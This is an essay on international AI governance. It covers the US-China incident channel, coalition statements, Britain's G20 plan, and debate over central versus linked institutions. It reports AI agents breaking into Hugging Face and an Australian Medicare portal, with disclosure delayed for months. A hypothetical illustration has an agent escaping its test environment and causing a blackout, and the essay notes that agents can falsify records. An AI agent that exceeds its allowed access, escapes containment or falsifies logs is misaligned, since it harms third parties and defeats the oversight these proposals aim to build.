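One reasonable argument for the American position is that countries without AI developers lose little by voting to restrict AI developers, while the United States would bear much of the burden. But a serious accident would harm those countries too, so they have a stake in the rules even if they have no developers to regulate. Much of the disagreement over venues is about which of these facts should count for more.

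The American lead in AI could justify either more or less cooperation. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But a country that expects its rivals to catch up might want to agree on limits while it still has the most influence over the terms.

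### China

China has consistently said that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) also says that the Security Council is "duty-bound to assist". After the September 2026 summit in Washington, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should have the main role and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

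China has a veto in the UN Security Council, and developing countries, which share many of its concerns about access to technology, hold a majority in the General Assembly. Nothing the UN has created for AI so far gives inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

UN meetings also give China an audience for its complaints about American export controls. In his 2025 speech to the Council, Ma supported global AI governance and opposed "unilateralism and protectionism". In December 2026 Guo accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. New American rules had just stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A rule against discriminating between countries in AI would help China get hardware that Washington now withholds.

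China also favours venues where it can set the agenda. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. This is consistent with the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 signatories including China. China says the organisation will support the UN, but by early December there was little public evidence of it doing any work, so it is too early to say whether it will do so or compete with the UN. It would be a rival body in Morse and Keohane's sense only if it began to write different rules or draw members' effort away from the UN.

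China's support for open cooperation has limits too. Gulf News reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and can hack. Like Washington, Beijing wants to decide for itself which technology leaves the country.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the American side complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese side complained about American "restrictions and pressure". The US National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, described the talks to the press.

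In 2026 economic officials took over. After Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in Beijing that May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In July China was still deciding which ministries would take part, according to Quartz (2026).

Bessent proposed the incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. By the end of that week, the two presidents had agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to AFP's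 *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" for the subject of the dialogue.

The US Treasury leads the AI dialogue with China for the American side. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for the Chinese side, within the two countries' existing trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry, which reports on these consultations, as saying the September meeting was the first AI dialogue held as part of them.

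Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements had left much unclear.

| Question | What officials have said | What remains undefined |
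|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Bessent and He lead the dialogue | Who will staff the incident channel |
| What is an incident? | Something "serious" that involves one side's models | The threshold, and whether theft or criminal misuse counts |
| What happens next? | One side promptly warns the other | Whether the other must reply, share records or delay a response |
| What else will they discuss? | Testing models before release and keeping humans in control | How much either side will reveal about its own models |

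The missing definition could affect what governments have to report. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If only incidents that affect the other country count, the United States would have had nothing to report. If any serious loss of control counts, it would have had to tell China about a weakness in an American laboratory, perhaps before OpenAI had fixed it. China would have the same difficulty with its own developers.

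The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so it is a weaker commitment than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing.

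### What follows from starting in trade talks

The channel may have started with economic officials mainly because Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him. Starting there has some advantages, because trade negotiators meet often and Bessent and He can take a problem straight to their presidents. The Treasury also has its own reasons to worry about AI. In May Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software as AI models became more capable.

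Economic talks may also survive a crisis better than military ones. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate and crime, but its list of cancelled and suspended talks did not include economic ones.

On the other hand, if the alert channel is part of trade talks, either government could use it as leverage. In September the United States and China extended their tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, China could stop sending alerts in protest, or the United States could demand a concession for sending its own.

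Chips may still affect the relationship even if they are kept off the agenda. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury was therefore helping to slow Chinese AI while asking China for early warning of AI accidents.

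Finance officials can't judge a dangerous AI incident without help. The US government's main testers of AI models are in the Commerce Department, and military crises go through separate channels. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. The two armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

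If an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, Chinese officers would probably notice first, but the explanation that it was an accident might go to an economic ministry. The officers would need that explanation before they decided how to respond, and neither government has said publicly how it would reach them.

### Finland's statement and Britain's G20 plan

Governments with less influence over AI can increase it by acting together. On 21 September the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a joint statement that 20 countries and the European Union had endorsed. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are among them, according to a column in The Indian Express. The endorsers say that AI should remain under human direction, and they ask developers to test systems before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask governments to build common safety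 standards, and UN members to use existing efforts while exploring a new international institution.

Most of these governments would gain more from such rules than they would give up. They would learn about foreign models that their citizens and companies use, and few have frontier developers to restrict. A coalition also lets them write a text without first overcoming American or Chinese objections. But the United States and China, whose developers matter most, did not sign, and neither did India. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that coalitions like this one and the US-China deal might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes.

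Britain plans to use the G20, which already includes all three. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the group. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

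The G20 presidency gives Britain control of the agenda for a year, but the group works by consensus, so the United States could block anything it considers global regulation. A general principle of human control should be the easiest to agree on, because Xi and Trump have both endorsed some version of it. Disclosure and independent checks will probably be much harder, because they would require governments to get information from companies and share it.

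Britain would benefit from those parts more than most countries. It has one of the best government testing institutes, and Washington cut off that institute's early access to new American models for part of the autumn. An international commitment would make it harder for Washington to do this again. The commitment may also let the British government put off a domestic law, since Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the government did put off the law and the compact failed, Britain would have neither an international agreement nor a domestic law.

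### Developing countries

Most developing countries prefer forums open to every state, where they have a majority and don't depend on a host's invitation. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultation for the Global Dialogue. According to *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026), many representatives in Geneva argued that governing AI could not be separated from infrastructure, computing power and trained people. For much of the world, the immediate danger is being left out of the AI economy, and rules for frontier models won't prevent that.

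Komaitis also thought that these concerns were politely acknowledged in the main sessions and then mostly set aside. This seems to conflict with the co-chairs' summary, which gave a prominent place to AI divides and capacity, but a demand can appear in a summary without anyone funding it. A majority in the Assembly can call for shared computing power, but companies and rich governments own most of the machines.

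This makes China's offers attractive. Xi has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and promised to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. The Daily Jagran reports that he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies. A government that accepts may get useful technology sooner than it would through the UN, but it will also depend more on China.

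Open forums have a drawback for developing countries as well. Komaitis argues that, to keep everyone involved, the Dialogue gave little attention to monopolies, mass surveillance, military AI and lost jobs. If those disputes move to smaller meetings, many of the countries that wanted a universal forum won't be there.

Developing countries differ in what they want. Kenya signed the Finnish-led statement and India did not. India belongs to the G20 and BRICS and hosted an AI summit in 2026, so it depends less on universal meetings than do small states that are not invited to other meetings.

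### Companies

Companies have no votes at the UN, and Komaitis criticises the Dialogue for merely consulting them, along with civil society groups and open-source developers. He quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS as saying that some major developers did not attend. Those developers already had access to more powerful people. The heads of three companies briefed the Council in September, and six companies are now carrying out the White House accord.

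Several leading developers have nevertheless asked for limits. According to the Indian Express column, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry on 12 September to slow down and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to control the pace. In July, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had asked the US government to regulate AI and slow its advance.

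Critics suspect that these companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $40 million. Officials at a venue who hear mainly from large companies are more likely to miss this problem, or to adopt those companies' practices as the standard. Drug companies benefited from moving patents to trade talks partly because they had more influence with trade negotiators than patients did.

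The comparison with drug patents is limited, because the drug companies wanted more rights, while some AI companies are asking for restrictions that would also apply to them. Employees may own shares in their company, but asking the government to slow it down seems unlikely to raise the value of those shares. The details of a rule are better evidence of who it would benefit than the motives of its supporters. A testing requirement that applies only above a very high level of computing power would spare most small developers, while a ban on publishing the weights of capable models would protect companies that sell access to closed ones.

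A large American developer that expects regulation at home also has a commercial reason to want the same rules in China, so it may favour a stronger international body than the White House does. Altman did when he said AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A company such as Hugging Face, which depends on openly shared models, has more reason to fear rules that a few governments and their largest developers write together.

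## Should AI have one central body or several linked ones?

If governments and companies each favour the venue that suits them, one remedy is a single body that none of them can avoid. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) set out most of the arguments for and against such a body before the current AI boom began. It defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is fairly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

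### What a central body gains and risks

A central body has more political weight than scattered ones. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. Scattered bodies can also undermine each other. For decades the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not amend the treaty to address this until 2016.

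Centralisation also saves effort. Small states and campaign groups can't afford to send people to every meeting, and machine-learning specialists are too scarce for each AI body to have its own team.

Big institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 participants took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected agreement on AI to be especially difficult because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more about AI than governments do.

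A central body may fail to adapt when the technology changes. It also gives lobbyists a single target, although a system of several bodies favours those rich enough to lobby all of them. If a central body fails publicly, governments may lose interest in better proposals, and if it survives without achieving much, it can block them.

There is also a trade-off between participation and strictness. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States has since left it twice.

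Forum shopping could count for or against centralisation. Moving to another forum can break a deadlock, as it did with landmines, but powerful states have done it most successfully. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, while a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They also doubted that any structure could resolve a conflict between great powers.

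### The case for linked institutions

The Carnegie Endowment argues for several institutions because AI governance involves four different jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. It doesn't expect these institutions to fit together on their own. It cites cyber security as an example of how badly a field can fragment when major powers disagree, so it wants governments to negotiate shared principles early.

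*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) calls the existing arrangement a weak regime complex because the institutions mostly work in isolation and their agreements are vague. All G20 members support fairness in AI, for example, but the European Union restricts facial recognition while China allows systems that recognise ethnicity. By 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics were working with the agency to carry it out.

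Roberts and colleagues nevertheless reject an "IAEA for AI". In their view, AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, and a body covering all of AI would need unprecedented access to companies, which would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. The IAEA gained substantial powers only after 1968, helped by a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons. There was no such consensus about AI. Roberts and colleagues would instead strengthen the links between existing bodies, with common targets, shared information and a way to resolve conflicts. For example, the G20 could delegate technical work on AI to the OECD, as it has done on international tax. They admit that relying on several linked bodies makes it easier for governments and companies to avoid responsibility.

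*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) treats duplication as an advantage. It compares AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one fails. It also points out that institutions already use each other's ideas, as when a G7 discussion in 2016 led to the OECD's AI principles in 2019, which the G20 then used. Brookings and CEPS, the think tanks behind the paper, receive money from large technology companies but say that donations don't influence the findings.

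The comparison with the internet has a weakness. The internet's many independent networks work together because they all use the same protocols for passing data, but AI bodies have no common protocol for passing warnings to one another.

Different institutions can arrive at similar policies. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 documents from the African Union, the G20 and two groupings of Asian and Pacific states, APEC and ASEAN. A language model did the initial coding, and the researchers checked the quotations by hand. All four bodies had the same ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, though they may not achieve the same results. The ten priorities don't include safety or loss of control. A system of several bodies may therefore be better at spreading skills than at containing dangerous agents.

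### The case for a central authority

Advocates of a central authority often have the most extreme danger in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI will probably destroy humanity on the current path.

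The proposed treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²² and move all large groups of AI chips into declared facilities. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. States outside the treaty could not get AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities to stop a state from building superintelligence.

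Scher and colleagues argue that one project anywhere could endanger everyone. If they are right, redundancy among linked bodies would help little, because a ban fails if even one project can evade it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The proposal addresses slow decision-making by letting the technical body's director change training limits immediately when a delay would be dangerous. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

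Limits on training would not be enough for long, however, because better algorithms need less computation to train the same model. At the threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would fall below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, so it requires monitoring scientists as well as chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think letting a few companies race to superintelligence poses a greater risk of tyranny. Many people who accept limits on data centres would probably refuse limits on research.

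In the online magazine Persuasion in 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also called for an international prohibition. Miotti argues that AI development can be monitored because the supply chain for chips is narrow and satellites can spot the largest data centres.

Even the drafted treaty is less centralised than it appears. Scher and colleagues expect its contents to be split across several agreements, and American and Chinese intelligence services would do much of the compliance checking.

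### What the events of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent events support the argument about slowness. The UN took eleven months to turn its commitment to a scientific panel into a founding resolution, and the Panel's first report came ten months later. This was fast for the UN, but at the rate of progress the Panel reported, AI agents' capacity on software tasks would have doubled three to five times in those 21 months. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel within a week of the American proposal, partly because they left most of it undefined.

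Participation in a central body also looks harder to secure. The United States still opposes global regulation of AI. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser urged governments at the Security Council in September 2026 to build their own institutions and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. 尚 and 谭 add that France wanted a global mechanism within the UN, while Russia insisted on dialogue by consensus. A central body with binding majority votes could not satisfy all three countries.

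The case for several linked bodies has become stronger in one respect. The International AI Safety Report continued after the United States withdrew its support, and national institutes kept testing models after the AI summits stopped focusing on safety. But when the US government cut off Britain's early access to new American models, no other institution could restore it. A network can still have a single point of failure if all its members depend on something that one government controls.

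Fragmentation has also become harder for small states to manage. To follow AI diplomacy, they now have to watch the Panel, the Global Dialogue, the summits and the new organisation in Shanghai, among others. The heads of leading AI companies have told the Security Council that loss of control is a serious danger. This weakens the objection that nobody agrees there is an extreme risk, though governments still disagree about what to do.

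The best evidence that the present system is too loose comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government emails. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it more than a week later.

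OpenAI said it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia had not detected the intrusion itself. Many AI bodies existed by then, but no international one had a rule requiring anyone to tell Australia.

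Governments could fix this without creating a central authority, because a duty to report within a day would help whichever body received the report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician whom Jose and Thomas quote, would start by enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws might be used to punish a developer, but they don't assign responsibility for warning other governments or investigating.

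### An invented incident

The illustrative design below combines parts of several published proposals. It uses separate institutions but sets rules in advance for passing a case between them.

Suppose a company in a country called Averna is testing an AI agent that studies electricity prices. The agent escapes from its test environment, gets into the control system of a power company in another country, Belmar, and changes the settings. Two transformers burn out, and 400,000 homes lose power for nine hours. People in Belmar don't yet know that the agent did this without being told to.

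Both countries belong to an AI agency with its own inspectors and a board of 21 governments, each with one vote. Members have agreed on a containment standard that requires developers to keep outside networks out of reach of any agent that can hack during tests. The standard comes from the open letter that scientists published in October 2026.

| Step | Who acts | Rule in the illustration | Where the idea comes from |
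|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Either government | Short notice within 24 hours of discovery | Bengio and Altman at the Council; the scientists' letter |
| Explanation | The developer's government | Acknowledges within 36 hours; explains within five days | Scher and colleagues |
| Facts | Agency inspectors | Access within 24 hours of a majority vote by the board | Scher and colleagues for the deadline; the IAEA for the vote |
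| Judgement | The agency's board | Majority vote on whether the state enforced the containment standard | Trager and colleagues' 2023 plan to certify states; the IAEA for the vote |
| Referral | The agency's board | Sends a serious breach to the Council and the Assembly if the state has not corrected it within 30 days | The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent |
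| Consequences | The Council and member governments | Binding orders from the Council; trade limits by members | The UN Charter; Trager and colleagues' 2023 plan |

The 24 hours for a notice and the 30 days for a correction are placeholders. The majority votes are a deliberate change from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which requires the Executive Council to approve special inspections by consensus. Under that rule, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratory.

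The reporting duty covers any agent that enters a foreign system without permission. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reports that before their September summit, the United States and China discussed a higher threshold, which would cover incidents that reach a national security level. A blackout would probably qualify, but the Medicare breach might not. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Amodei called for a system for reporting serious incidents and that China called for emergency response mechanisms. Reporting may therefore be the easiest part of the design to agree on.

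### When everyone cooperates

Belmar's engineers first suspect a fault and then an attack. On the second day they trace the commands to a data centre in Averna and notify the agency. Their notice describes what happened and when, without accusing anyone. The agency forwards the notice to Averna, which acknowledges it on time.

The developer finds the agent's activity in its records, shuts the agent down and tells its government. Averna files its own notice and uses a secure channel to assure Belmar that nobody ordered the blackout. Xinhua reports that Altman asked the Council for channels like this, connecting governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

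The board votes for an inspection, with Averna's support. Agents can falsify records, so the inspectors compare the developer's logs with those of the power company and the data centre. They find that the test environment had an open internet connection. They report this and leave the board to interpret it. The board finds, by 19 votes to none with two abstentions, that the developer broke the containment standard and that Averna's regulator had never checked. Averna suspends the tests and begins inspecting its laboratories within 30 days, so the board doesn't refer the case.

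The process ends there, and Belmar still has to pay for the transformers. The agency isn't a court, so the power company would have to sue the developer in Averna. A compensation rule could give Belmar another way to recover the cost. A 1972 treaty requires a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris there in 1978. Governments could accept similar liability for agents built in their territory and recover the money from developers.

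### When a permanent member uses its veto

Now suppose Averna is a permanent member of the Security Council. It admits the inspectors but disputes their conclusions and refuses to change anything. The board finds a breach by 13 votes to 5, with three abstentions, and Averna can't block the finding. After 30 days the board refers the case. Nine Council members vote to put it on the agenda. Eleven then vote to order Averna to suspend the tests, but Averna vetoes the resolution.

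This time the process stops at enforcement. The finding remains on record, and the General Assembly will debate the veto, but the tests can continue. A single central body would probably have done no better, because Averna would have refused to join one that could give it orders.

Members could escalate the case without the Council through an automatic market penalty. They could agree in advance that a state with an uncorrected breach loses its certificate after 30 days, and with it the right to sell AI products to other members, unless the board votes to wait. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the penalty would take effect if governments failed to agree on a delay.

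The board could still vote to wait every time. Member governments will not want to cut off Averna's models if their hospitals and banks depend on them. A ban on new products from the one developer that broke the standard would hurt Averna less, but members would be more likely to apply it.

### When the developer's state refuses access

In the last version, Averna acknowledges the notice but says that the laboratory does secret military work. The board votes for an inspection, and Averna keeps the inspectors out.

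Belmar's records show that the commands came from Averna, but not whether an agent escaped, the government sent it or a criminal had rented the servers. The inspectors can describe the damage and trace the route, but they can't tell whether the developer followed the containment standard. The board therefore has little basis for a judgement, and the process stalls before any veto matters. Some evidence might come from cloud companies in other countries or from the developer's staff. Scher and colleagues would require members to offer whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation.

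The most useful additional rule would make refusing to admit inspectors a breach in itself. A 24-hour wait outside is easy to verify, so the agency's director could report it to the board and the Council without a vote. Members could then stop exporting chips to Averna until it let the inspectors in.

The board could also draw conclusions from the refusal. After mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, because Albania had exclusive control of the area. The board could likewise presume that the developer had broken the standard unless Averna showed otherwise.

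Governments might abuse such a rule. Belmar could exaggerate or stage an incident to get experts into a rival's laboratory, and Averna may have genuine secrets to protect. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 of these inspections a year in each country and let inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Both sides would have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved people, making it harder for a state to delay inspections by rejecting one team after another.

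If Averna could do without foreign chips, it might still refuse. Belmar would then have to decide how to respond to the blackout without knowing whether it was an accident or an attack.
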